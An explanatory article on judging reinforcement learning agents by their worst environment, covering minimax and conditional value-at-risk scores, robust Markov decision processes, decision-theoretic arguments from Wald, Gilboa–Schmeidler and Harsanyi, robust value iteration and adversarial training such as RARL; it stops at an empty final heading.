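# Judging agents by their worst environment: minimax, conditional value-at-risk, and what these scores miss

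## What does it mean to judge an agent by its worst environment?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Developers mostly train agents in simulators, which rarely match the conditions the agents meet afterwards. Testers therefore run the trained agent in several versions of its task and reduce its scores to one number. That number is usually the average, but in worst-case evaluation it is the score from the environment where the agent does worst.

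*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for this kind of testing, includes a simulated robot called Walker, a two-dimensional, two-legged figure with seven body parts that has to walk forward by applying torques at six hinges. Suppose that its body mass and the friction of the ground vary. A gait that suits a light body on a high-friction floor may make a heavy one fall.

### Policies, environments and returns

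The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, builds it from a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each transition, a distribution over starting states, and the transition probabilities $P$, which give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. For Walker, a state consists of the positions and velocities of the body parts, and an action is a choice of torques. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

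A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it observes. In its most general form it may use everything that has happened in the run so far; a stationary policy looks only at the current state. The return is the total reward of one run, usually discounted, so that a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value, with $\gamma$ below 1. Chance enters through the physics and sometimes through the policy, so the return differs from run to run. Its average over runs is the expected return:

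$$R(\pi, P) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

An environment is one full specification of dynamics, starting states and reward. For example, Walker with a particular mass and friction is one environment. The nominal environment is the reference setting before any variation, and the environment set is the collection over which the tester takes the worst case. Papers on robust decision processes call this collection the uncertainty set. Sometimes the set represents uncertainty about the true dynamics. If engineers have estimated the transition probabilities $P$ from limited data, Grand-Clément suggests that they can include every $P$ close enough to the estimate and allow more slack for transitions they have seen less often.

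The worst-case score of a policy is then its lowest expected return over the set $\mathcal{P}$:

$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} R(\pi, P)$$

*Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) calls the same quantity the robust policy value, in the simpler setting of one-step decisions. It distinguishes the environments that supply the training data from the full set in which the policy has to work, and takes the minimum over the full set, including environments that nobody has observed.

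In practice the tester builds the set by hand. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) trains a walker under nominal physics, then scales mass, inertia, friction and torque one at a time, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the nominal value in steps of 0.1. Separate sweeps need few runs and are easy to read, but they never test a heavy body on a slippery floor. If only that combination makes the walker fall, the test will miss it.

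### Three ways to get one score

Take five equally likely environments and three policies with the following expected returns (the numbers are invented).

| Policy | Nominal | Light body | Grippy floor | Heavy body | Heavy body, slippery floor | Mean | Minimum | Average of worst 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 5 | **69** | 5 | 22.5 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 35 | 30 | 43 | **30** | 32.5 |
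| C | 80 | 80 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 64 | 20 | **40** |

Each of the three policies is best on one score. A has the highest mean. B, which is mediocre everywhere, has the highest minimum. C has the highest average over the worst 40% of environments, here the two on the right. The mean is the usual measure in work on generalisation. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), for example, defines performance as expected return averaged over a distribution of settings. Domain randomization, which trains a policy on environments drawn at random from a fixed distribution, also optimises the mean.

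That last score is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 1 it is the mean, and as α shrinks it approaches the minimum. If we count an environment fractionally when the cutoff falls partway through it, B is the best policy for α below 0.28, C for α between 0.28 and 0.75, and A for α above 0.75. The choice of α therefore decides which policy to ship, and we can't determine α from the table alone.

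With the minimum, the tester doesn't have to make that choice or assign probabilities, which helps when nobody knows how often the robot will meet a slippery floor. Rigter (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, uses the need for probabilities to distinguish robust methods, which require only a list of plausible scenarios, from risk-sensitive methods, which weigh each outcome by its likelihood.

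A worst-case score can depend heavily on whether an environment is on the list, however rare that environment is. Suppose the heavy body on the slippery floor turns up once in a hundred deployments and the other four environments share the rest equally. A's mean rises from 69 to about 84, but the three minima stay the same because they don't depend on how often each environment occurs. If that environment is removed from the list, the minima become 40 for A, 35 for B and 60 for C, and B drops from first place to last.

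### Luck and environments

Each entry in the table is an average over runs, so the worst-case score doesn't show how much the return varies from run to run. C has an expected return of 20 with a heavy body on a slippery floor. Its worst-case score would be the same whether it shuffles along and gets 20 every time, or falls over at once in four runs out of five, for a return of 0, and walks well in the fifth, for 100.

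The table therefore involves two kinds of variation. One is luck between runs in a single environment, which Rigter and others call aleatoric uncertainty. The other is the difference between environments, combined with not knowing which one the policy will face, which is called epistemic uncertainty. More data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. In the driving example of *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), traffic lights and pedestrian crossings make journey times vary even when the agent knows the roads well.

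A worst-case score guards against a bad environment but is neutral towards bad luck within it. Rigter considers this neutrality natural when the policy will run many times in the same environment, because good and bad runs then average out. That reasoning suits a factory with a thousand walkers better than a patient choosing a course of treatment, who gets only one run.

*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposes measuring the effect of luck by running one fixed policy many times, then reporting the spread of the returns (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles) and their CVaR (the average of the worst runs). This CVaR uses the same formula as the last column of the table but applies it to runs instead of environments, so readers need to know which one a paper is averaging over. The same choice arises in *Epistemic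 Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which uses a risk-averse utility function. Applying that function to the return of each run penalizes the policy for luck, while applying it to the expected return in each environment penalizes only differences between environments. Chan and colleagues also measure how much results change when training is repeated from scratch. That variation belongs to the training algorithm, since each repetition yields a different policy.

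The tester partly decides which variations count as separate environments and which count as luck within one. The experiments in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) vary a robot's torso mass and friction, and average each trained policy's return over 20 episodes with different random starts. A bad starting pose therefore counts as luck, and the return from that episode is averaged with the others. If the experimenters had treated each starting pose as a separate environment, the worst pose could have determined the score.

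### Worst run, worst environment, worst adversary

"Worst case" has at least three meanings in this literature, and they can rank policies differently. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) separately defines two of them, the return in the worst run and the average return in the worst environment. It illustrates the first with an example from Heger that has a single, fully known environment. One policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ but gets only 44 + 2γ in its worst run, while another always gets 310 + 2γ. Most people would give up one point of expected return to avoid that worst run. But because there is only one environment, the average return in the worst environment is the same as the expected return, which ranks the riskier policy higher.

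Judging a policy by its worst run is a problem because almost any policy does terribly if the run is unlucky enough. García and Fernández report that Gaskett tested a learning rule of this type in a simulated cliff world with random outcomes and found it so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good.

In the third meaning, an imaginary adversary may change the dynamics at every step of a run. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, call this the dynamic model; in the static model, one environment lasts for the whole run. The adversary can choose never to switch, so the dynamic worst case is never better than the static one, and it can be far worse. In an example from Grand-Clément, there are two states and the agent makes no decisions. It earns 1 for each step on which it stays put and 0 for each step on which it moves. One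 rule sends the agent to the left-hand state from anywhere, another sends it to the right-hand state from anywhere, and the environment set contains both rules and all their mixtures. If the environment is fixed and γ = 0.9, even the least favourable mixture gives a return of about 5 out of a possible 10. An adversary who alternates between the two rules can keep the agent moving forever, which gives a return of 0.

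Switching also removes the benefit of learning about the environment while acting in it. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions leads to a rewarding state and the other to a worthless one, and the two environments differ only in which action is which. The best policy without memory tosses a coin at every visit and has a worst-case return of about 2.4 at γ = 0.9. A policy that tosses the coin once and remembers the result gets about 4.3, because the environment it has identified stays the same. If an adversary can swap the actions between visits, no policy can guarantee more than about 2.4.

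The static model is the right one for Walker, since the robot's mass does not change during a run. Zouitine and colleagues think the static model also suits most practical cases, although the classic algorithms and most recent ones use the dynamic model. The two models agree for stationary policies if the environment set is rectangular, meaning that the adversary may choose the dynamics separately for each state and action. A set of masses and frictions is not rectangular, because the same mass applies in every state. Without further qualification, then, "worst-case score" means the average score in the worst environment, with the environment fixed for each run.

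### Worst cases at a distance: ρ-robustness

A single minimum over a large environment set doesn't show how far conditions had to drift before the policy failed. In *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead report a minimum for each distance from the nominal environment. They arrange environments on a square grid, with mass along one side, friction along the other and the nominal environment in the centre. A cell's distance ρ is the number of grid steps from the centre in mass or in friction, whichever is larger, so the cells at a given distance form a square ring. A policy's ρ-robustness is its lowest average reward in the ring at distance ρ.

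One of their tests uses a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. They change its torso mass by up to 4.5 kg in either direction, in steps of 1.5 kg, and scale friction by factors from 0.4 to 2.5. That makes 49 environments, and they run each policy for 25 episodes in each. The baseline policy comes from PPO, a standard training algorithm. The others come from a variant that trains against pessimistic estimates of future reward and penalises estimates that change too steeply from one state to the next; λ is the strength of the penalty. These are the results for a bounding gait, for the baseline and two of the four penalty strengths:

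| Policy | ρ = 0 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 2 | ρ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 11.3 | 11.2 | 10.5 | 9.0 |
| Variant, λ = 0.01 | 13.5 | 12.4 | 10.8 | 9.1 |
| Variant, λ = 0.001 | 14.2 | 13.6 | 11.6 | 3.1 |

(The paper's own caption describes these values as averages over the perturbed environments. Its formula takes a minimum, and they are worst cases only if the formula is what the experimenters computed.)

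The policy with λ = 0.001 is the best of the five at the first three distances and the worst at the last. Chen and colleagues name it the best setting for bounding. That is fair if the robot never carries more than 3 kg extra and friction stays between 0.6 and 2 times nominal, the range that ρ = 2 covers. On the full grid, the policy's worst-case score is 3.1, and plain PPO beats it easily. A collapse in one of the outer ring's 24 cells would be enough to produce that score.

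The measure covers only the cells exactly ρ steps from the nominal environment, whereas a conventional worst case would also include everything nearer, so the value can rise with distance. In a test on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, one policy scores 5,554 in the nominal environment and 5,801 in the ring around it. The conventional score is the lowest value at any distance up to and including ρ. Distance is counted in grid steps, whose size the experimenters chose. On the Go2 grid, one step towards a slippery floor lowers the friction factor by 0.2, while one step towards a grippy floor raises it by 0.5.

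## Why rank agents by the worst case rather than the average?

In the table of invented policies, B has the highest minimum but scores lower than both A and C in four of the five environments, so anyone who deploys B needs a good reason. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, gives the usual one, which is that a policy learned in the nominal environment may fail catastrophically when conditions change slightly. This matters most in applications such as driving and clinical trials. The risk justifies testing in bad environments, but it doesn't explain why the worst one alone should decide the ranking, since the mean counts bad environments too.

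### Wald's rule

The rule is older than reinforcement learning. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, considers an experimenter who must decide without knowing which probability distribution generates the data. Each decision procedure has a risk, meaning its expected loss plus the expected cost of the observations, and the risk depends on the true distribution. Sometimes one procedure's risk is never higher than another's and is lower for some distributions. For example, the average of nine observations is a better guide than their median to whether a normal distribution has a negative or a positive mean. More often, each procedure is best in some cases, as A, B and C are in the table.

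An experimenter who has a prior (a probability for each possible distribution) can choose the procedure with the lowest average risk. But Wald thinks that in many problems no prior exists, and that where one does, the experimenter usually doesn't know it. In those cases, he thinks it is generally reasonable to follow the minimax rule, which chooses the procedure with the lowest maximum risk. With rewards instead of losses, the rule becomes maximin, and it picks B.

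Wald also reads the problem as a game in which Nature picks the distribution, the experimenter picks the procedure, and whatever one loses the other gains. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared decision criteria for such games axiomatically. Wald acknowledged that Nature hardly wants to hurt anyone, but suggested that since the experimenter doesn't know Nature's choice, it is "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if Nature did. The objection persists, and *Robust Successor Features* (2026) calls worst-case analysis overly pessimistic because it assumes an adversarial environment, and favours work that averages over the environment set.

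The rule is more pessimistic in some problems than in others. Wald shows that, under weak conditions, a minimax procedure also has the best average under some prior. He calls this prior the least favourable because it makes the best achievable average as bad as possible. In the table, the least favourable prior puts all its weight on the heavy body and slippery floor. B is the best policy there, with 30, and earns at least 30 everywhere else, so the best achievable average is at least 30 under any prior. Ranking these policies by their minimum therefore amounts to assuming that the robot will certainly meet that environment. But in the earlier example where two environments differ only in which of two actions leads to the reward, the least favourable prior is fifty-fifty, which few people would call pessimistic.

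### A guarantee for every mixture

A better defence of the rule needs no hostile Nature. Suppose that a share $w_e$ of deployments takes place in environment $e$, where the policy has expected return $R_e$, and let $m$ be the policy's minimum over the set. The shares are non-negative and add up to 1, so

$$\sum_e w_e R_e \;\ge\; \sum_e w_e\, m \;=\; m,$$

with equality when every deployment takes place in the worst environment. The minimum over the set is therefore also the minimum over all mixtures of the set.

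So B will average at least 30 whatever share of deployments each environment makes up, and no other policy in the table has as high a guaranteed minimum. If four deployments in five involve the heavy body on the slippery floor and the other environments share the rest equally, A averages 21, C 31 and B about 33. The guarantee is most useful to a developer who can list the conditions a product will face but can't control who buys it.

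The guarantee holds only for mixtures of whole deployments. In the two-state example, the agent earns 1 for each step on which it stays put. Starting on the left with γ = 0.9, it gets 10 if the rule always sends it left and 9 if the rule always sends it right, so any mix of such deployments averages at least 9. But if a coin toss picks the rule afresh at every step, the agent averages only 5. These halfway dynamics are a separate environment, which the guarantee covers only if the tester includes it. Similarly, tests at 5 kg and 10 kg don't guarantee anything about a robot that weighs 7.5 kg.

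### Losses that nothing makes up for

An average lets good results in some environments offset bad results in others. That is harmless if a bad result is a slow walk, but not if it is an injury.

The same problem arises over time. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees assume that every mistake is recoverable, and essentially try everything. They instead treat the payoff in each round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and maximise the product of the payoffs. Suppose one agent has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each of 100 rounds, while another is completely safe in 99 rounds and certain to cause a catastrophe in the remaining one. Their average payoffs are both 0.99, but the first agent has a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout and the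 second has none. A product of probabilities can't exceed its smallest factor, so an agent's chance of getting through every round is at most its chance in the worst one. The same limit applies to a system that has to survive in several environments one after another.

This supports giving failures a lot of weight, but it doesn't quite support using the minimum, because the minimum doesn't reflect how often the danger recurs. An agent with a 99% chance of surviving each round has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000 rounds, but its minimum stays at 0.99.

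Irreversibility by itself doesn't rule out maximising expected reward either. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent's only objective is to maximise reward, which requires avoiding catastrophe. It mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm and asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. The argument for the worst case is stronger when harm in one environment and benefit in another fall on different people, or can't sensibly be measured on the same scale. Even then, one alternative is to cap the probability of the most serious errors and optimise the rest within that limit. Wald's theory allows for this, and he notes that an experimenter may want such a cap when some errors cause deaths and others only lose money.

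### Shortcuts that stop working

A high average over the training environments can also come from a correlation that won't last. Saengkyongam and colleagues analyze this problem in one-step decisions, such as choosing a drug dose. The policy sees some of the patient's features but not others, such as genetic factors.

In Saengkyongam and colleagues' main example, a hidden factor $U$ raises the reward of one action and lowers the reward of the other by the same amount. The agent sees a feature $X^1 = \gamma_e U + \text{noise}$, where $\gamma_e$ (not a discount factor) depends on the environment. The figures here assume that $U$ and the noise are standard normal, and they omit the effect of a second visible feature, which is the same everywhere. A policy that picks the first action when $X^1$ is positive and the other action otherwise earns about 0.56 per decision where $\gamma_e = 1$, 0 where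 $\gamma_e = 0$, and −0.56 where $\gamma_e = -1$. A policy that ignores $X^1$ earns 0 everywhere. If $\gamma_e$ is 1 in nine environments out of ten and −1 in the tenth, the policy that uses $X^1$ has the higher mean (0.45 against 0) but the lower minimum (−0.56 against 0).

Saengkyongam and colleagues call a set of features invariant if, for policies that use only those features, the features predict the reward in the same way in every environment. They prove that a tester can sometimes find the policy with the best worst case without computing any minimum. Among the policies that rely on invariant features, take the one with the best average over the training environments. It has the best worst case of all policies over the full set, unseen environments included, under these conditions:

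- Environments affect the reward only by changing the distribution of the features, visible or hidden, and at least one invariant set exists.
- Every hidden variable influences the reward directly.
- For every environment, the full set contains another with the same distribution of visible features in which the unstable ones carry no information about the hidden variables.
- Features that pass as invariant in the training environments are invariant everywhere, which requires training environments that differ enough to expose the others.

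The result depends mostly on the third condition, which ensures that the set includes an environment where the shortcut is useless, so no policy can improve its worst case by using it. Without the second and third conditions, a weaker result still holds: in every environment, the chosen policy does at least as well as always taking the same action. If there are no hidden variables, this approach is unnecessary because ordinary training on the pooled data already gives the best worst case.

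The evidence from real data is modest. Saengkyongam and colleagues used records of 5,700 patients on warfarin, a blood thinner, from 21 research groups, which they sorted into four clusters to stand for continents. They trained dosing policies on three clusters and tested them on the fourth. The invariant policies did about as well as the ordinary ones. They did better on most test clusters only after the researchers removed two genetic factors from the data and added an artificial feature whose link to those factors varied between clusters. Even then, the invariant method failed to exclude the artificial feature in one cluster. The theory covers one-step decisions, and the paper leaves the extension to full reinforcement learning open.

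### What the axioms assume

Wald calls his rule reasonable but doesn't derive it from anything more basic. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, working paper 1986, journal version 1989) derives a closely related rule from conditions on a person's preferences. It starts from a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and urn B holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. People offered $100 for guessing the colour of a ball typically don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability of drawing black from urn B fits these preferences, since black and red would each have to be less likely than one half. The preferences do fit a set of probabilities. For example, someone who thinks the share of black balls in urn B could be anything from 30% to 70%, and who judges a bet by its lowest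 expected value, will value either bet on urn B at $30 and either bet on urn A at $50.

The theorem shows that preferences obey a short list of axioms exactly when the person ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some set of priors. Most of the axioms are standard, such as the requirement that preferences be transitive. Gilboa and Schmeidler add two that are less so:

- **Certainty-independence:** mixing two options with the same sure outcome never changes which of them the person prefers.
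- **Uncertainty aversion:** if the person is indifferent between two options, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

Urn B shows why someone might accept the second. If you toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, you win with probability one half whatever the urn contains. The two bets hedge each other, so the mixture is worth $50 instead of $30. The stronger independence axiom of ordinary expected-utility theory rules out such a gain.

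So the theorem supports worst-case ranking only for people who dislike unknown odds. Someone who is neutral about them can satisfy the same axioms with a set that contains a single prior, and will then simply maximise an average. The axioms also leave open which priors belong in the set. Gilboa and Schmeidler obtain Wald's criterion by interpreting it as the set of distributions that are possible in the statistical problem. (They mean worst-case loss, not the rival rule of Leonard Savage, which counts regret.)

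The theorem concerns the lowest expected value, not the worst outcome, and the difference matters for explaining people's choices. Ellsberg's *Abstract of Risk, Ambiguity, and The Savage Axioms* describes an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Minimax over single draws can't explain these preferences, because all four bets pay nothing in the worst draw. Comparing the bets by their lowest expected value across the possible contents of the urn explains them well. For a $100 prize, those values are about $33 for red, $0 for black, $67 for black or yellow, and $33 for red or yellow. If the urn's contents are the environment and each draw is a run, these preferences fit a score that averages over runs in each environment and then takes the worst average.

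An agent can also apply such a rule while it learns. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes agents that plan using lower expectations (roughly, the lowest expected values their current beliefs allow) and update those beliefs as they observe more.

### Harsanyi's flight to Chicago

The best-known attack on maximin is Harsanyi's *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), a critique of the philosopher John Rawls, who had used the principle in his theory of justice. In Harsanyi's example, you live in New York and have two job offers, one for a tedious, badly paid job in the city and one for an excellent job in Chicago that you would have to fly to. The worst outcome of the first choice is a poor job, and the worst outcome of the second is death in a plane crash. Maximin therefore rules out the Chicago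 job, however unlikely a crash is and however much you want the job, and by the same reasoning it rules out ever crossing a street.

Harsanyi attributes the problem to a lack of continuity. If death has a value of 0, the poor job 90 and the excellent one 100 (the numbers are invented), someone who maximises expected value will fly as long as the chance of a crash is below 10%. Someone who follows maximin will fly only if that chance is exactly zero, and will refuse even at one in a billion.

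A defender of worst-case scores can answer that the example treats bad luck as if it were an environment. Suppose you think the chance of a crash is between one in ten million and one in a hundred thousand. The lowest expected value of flying is then 99.999, so a follower of Gilboa and Schmeidler will board the plane. But the objection does apply when a tester lists a rare condition, such as the heavy body on the slippery floor, as its own environment, and testers often do this.

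Harsanyi grants that maximin sometimes gives sensible advice, but argues that it does so only where it performs about as well as maximising expected utility. That comparison needs probabilities, which are the main point of disagreement between him and Wald. A company with records from thousands of floors has little reason to ignore how many are slippery. Wald's doubt about priors is more convincing for a new product in a new market.

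The rule also ignores how often a policy fails. Take 100 equally likely environments and three more invented policies:

| Policy | Expected returns | Mean | Minimum | Average of worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 100 in 99 environments, 10 in one | **99.1** | 10 | **82** |
| E | 100 in 40 environments, 10 in 60 | 46 | 10 | 10 |
| F | 11 everywhere | 11 | **11** | 11 |

D fails in 1% of environments and E in 60%, yet their minima are equal. One could break the tie as Rawls does when comparing societies, by looking at the second-worst case, then the third, and so on. That puts D above E, but F, which is nearly useless everywhere, still comes first. (How much average return agents really lose when developers train them for the worst case is a matter for experiments.)

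One reply is to restrict the set to plausible environments. *Robust Successor Features* describes a common way to do this, which is to limit how far the dynamics may differ from those estimated from data. A small limit, called the robustness budget κ, excludes far-fetched dynamics. If the tester drops D's one bad environment as implausible, D's minimum rises from 10 to 100 and it wins easily. Dropping an environment is fairly safe when returns can't be negative. Even if it turns up in a share ε of deployments, the average is still at least (1 − ε) times the minimum over the rest, which is 99 for D if ε is 1%. But it isn't safe to drop an environment where the robot could kill someone. Calling an environment implausible is also already a rough judgement of its probability.

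The other reply is to keep the rare environments but average over the worst few per cent instead of taking the single worst. On the worst 5%, D scores 82, F 11 and E 10, which is a much more sensible order. But calculating this average requires a probability for each environment, and Wald proposed his rule for people who don't have those probabilities.

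## How is a policy with the best worst case computed?

With three policies and five environments, you can find the best minimum by reading a table. A real task has far too many policies for that, and often infinitely many environments. The standard model for the search is the robust Markov decision process, an ordinary Markov decision process whose transition probabilities $P$ may be any member of the environment set $\mathcal{P}$. The problem is to solve

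$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} R(\pi, P).$$

Grand-Clément traces the model to 1973, but research on it grew rapidly only in the mid-2000s. The usual references are Iyengar's *Robust Dynamic Programming* (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005). *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) credits the founding papers with showing that dynamic programming, the standard method for ordinary Markov decision processes, still works if the environment set is rectangular.

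### Robust value iteration

Dynamic programming assigns each state a value, which is the expected return from that state onwards. In an ordinary problem, the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, for the best available action. The robust Bellman equation adds a minimum over the transition probabilities:

$$v(s) = \max_{\pi(s)}\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\; \sum_a \pi(s,a) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\bigr]$$

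Here $\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy picks action $a$ in state $s$. Robust value iteration starts with a guess for every value, usually zero, computes the right-hand side for every state, and repeats with the results as the new guesses.

In an example with invented numbers, a robot is either walking or fallen. While walking, it can stride, which earns 3, or shuffle, which earns 2. A shuffling robot falls with probability 0.1. For striding, the engineers know only that this probability is between 0.1 and 0.5. A fallen robot earns nothing and gets up with probability 0.2 at each step. The discount factor is 0.9.

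| Sweep | Stride, worst case | Shuffle | Value of walking | Value of fallen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.35 | 4.43 | 4.43 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 5.24 | 5.64 | 5.64 | 1.19 |
| Limit | 14.19 | 15.14 | 15.14 | 9.73 |

In the first sweep all future values are zero, so only the immediate rewards count and striding has the higher value. In the second sweep a walking robot has a value of 3 and a fallen one 0. The worst case for striding is a fall probability of 0.5, which gives 3 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0) = 4.35. Shuffling gives 2 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0) = 4.43, and its value remains higher in every later sweep. The worst case is easy to find here because the expression is linear in the fall probability, so the minimum is always at one end of the interval.

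Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. In this example, 48 sweeps starting from zero are enough to get within 0.1 of the true values. If the engineers had used a single estimate of 0.2 for the chance of falling, they would have chosen to stride, with an expected return of about 18.3 from the walking state. If the true probability is 0.5, the expected return from striding is only 11.5. Shuffling has an expected return of 15.1 in both cases and is better whenever the true probability is above about 0.31.

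### Why the adversary has to choose state by state

The robust Bellman equation takes a separate minimum in every state. That gives the right answer only if an adversary could pick the transitions out of each state independently, which makes the set "s-rectangular". If the adversary can also choose separately for each action, as in the robot's set, the set is "sa-rectangular". Every action then has its own worst-case value, and the agent can take the action whose value is highest. When the set is only s-rectangular, a single choice by the adversary may affect several actions, and the agent may do better by randomizing, just as a coin toss protects someone betting on Ellsberg's urn B.

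Grand-Clément explains the role of rectangularity from the adversary's side. For a fixed, stationary policy, finding the worst environment is itself a Markov decision process. The adversary's actions are the allowed transition probabilities, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. Rectangularity lets the adversary choose transition probabilities in each state independently of its choices in other states, just as the agent can choose its actions in an ordinary Markov decision process.

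Another of his examples shows what goes wrong without it. Two states share an unknown parameter $p$ between 0 and 1, and only the first reward counts. In state 1 the best action pays $1-p$ on average. In state 2 the agent chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that wins 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise loses 1. Half of all runs start in each state. The robust Bellman equation sets $p=1$ in state 1 and $p=0$ in state 2, and concludes that the agent should refuse the gamble and can guarantee only 0. But $p$ can't be 0 and 1 at once. If the agent gambles half the time in state 2, it averages $p-\tfrac12$ there, and over both starting states it averages

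$$\tfrac12\bigl[(1-p) + (p-\tfrac12)\bigr] = \tfrac14$$

whatever $p$ is. The two states hedge each other, and a method that treats them separately misses the hedge. The right decision in state 2 also depends on where the run might have started, since an agent that always starts there should never gamble.

For general sets, even computing the worst-case score of one given policy is NP-hard, which means a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) credits Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) with a hardness result that covers convex sets. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) reports that approximating the score is also NP-hard.

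The proof that Grand-Clément presents starts from the classic hard problem of deciding whether $n$ cities, joined by some one-way roads, have a tour that visits every city exactly once and ends where it began. Each city becomes a state, and the agent starts in a home city and receives a reward of 1 whenever it is there. The agent makes no decisions. The adversary chooses the probability of taking each road, and the probabilities on the roads out of each city must add up to 1, as must those on the roads into it. The rule about roads into a city links the adversary's choices in different states, so the set isn't rectangular. It also guarantees that the average time between visits home is at most $n$ steps. The adversary therefore can't reduce the return below $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, and it can achieve that value only if the agent always takes exactly $n$ steps to get home, which requires a full tour.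 Computing the worst-case return would thus show whether a tour exists.

This result is about arbitrary sets. When only mass and friction vary, a tester can run the policy on a grid of values, although the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

Researchers can also replace a non-rectangular set with a rectangular one that contains it. The computed value is then a valid guarantee, but it may be far below the true worst-case value. For example, a rectangular adversary could make Walker heavy whenever it pushes off and light whenever it lands. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* describes weaker kinds of rectangularity that researchers have proposed because sa-rectangular sets can make policies too conservative. According to *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026), restricting the adversary more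 makes the values less conservative but the problems harder to solve.

If engineers estimate hundreds of transition probabilities from data, it is very unlikely that every estimate is off by the maximum amount in the harmful direction. A joint confidence region can exclude that combination, but *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) lists such regions among the natural sets that aren't rectangular.

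### When switching environments gains nothing

If the set of possible dynamics is rectangular, an adversary who can switch dynamics during a run does no more damage to a stationary policy than one who can't. This is because the adversary is then solving an ordinary Markov decision process, which always has an optimal solution that makes the same choice on every visit to a state.

The best achievable worst case can still differ between the two if the agent has memory, as in the earlier example where two environments differ only in which action leads to the reward (about 4.3 with memory, 2.4 without). That set is s-rectangular, since the uncertainty concerns a single state, but it doesn't include mixtures of the two environments. If we add all the mixtures, the adversary can fix an environment in which each action leads to the reward half the time. The agent then has nothing to learn, so memory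 no longer helps and the best worst case falls to 2.4.

Grand-Clément proves a general version of this. If the set is s-rectangular, closed and convex (containing all mixtures of its members), some stationary policy has the best worst case of all policies, including those with memory. The fixed and switching adversaries therefore give the same optimal value. Walker's masses and frictions don't meet these conditions, so people designing algorithms for similar robots have to choose between the two adversaries.

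### An adversary that pushes

Robots also have continuous states, so no algorithm can go through them one by one. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to represent policies and values. Its robust versions usually replace the exact minimum with a second learner trained to lower the first one's reward.

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) introduced a well-known example, RARL, in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They observe that errors in a simulator's physics act on the robot like extra forces. High friction, for instance, resembles a force at the points of contact that opposes the motion. So they train an adversary to push the robot, which avoids having to list possible masses and frictions. In the Walker task, the adversary applies a force to each foot. At every step both players see the state and act, and the adversary's reward is the robot's reward with the sign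 reversed. The robot's policy learns for a while against a frozen adversary, then the adversary learns against a frozen policy, and the cycle repeats.

The adversary can learn pushes that are less obvious but more harmful. For example, when a cart is moving fast while balancing a pole, the adversary pushes it in the direction of travel. A push the other way would do less harm, because the cart could slow down to steady the pole.

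The designer chooses the maximum force, which plays a role similar to the tail fraction α in CVaR. RARL is ordinary training if the maximum is zero, and the robot can't learn anything if it is too high. Pinto and colleagues trained robots at standard mass and friction and tested them at other values, where the RARL policies mostly earned more than ordinary ones. This supports treating errors as forces but doesn't guarantee robustness, because nobody has shown that the permitted forces can imitate a particular slippery floor. A learned adversary also finds the worst case only if it learns well, so a poor one would make a fragile policy look robust.

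### How the two learners can go wrong

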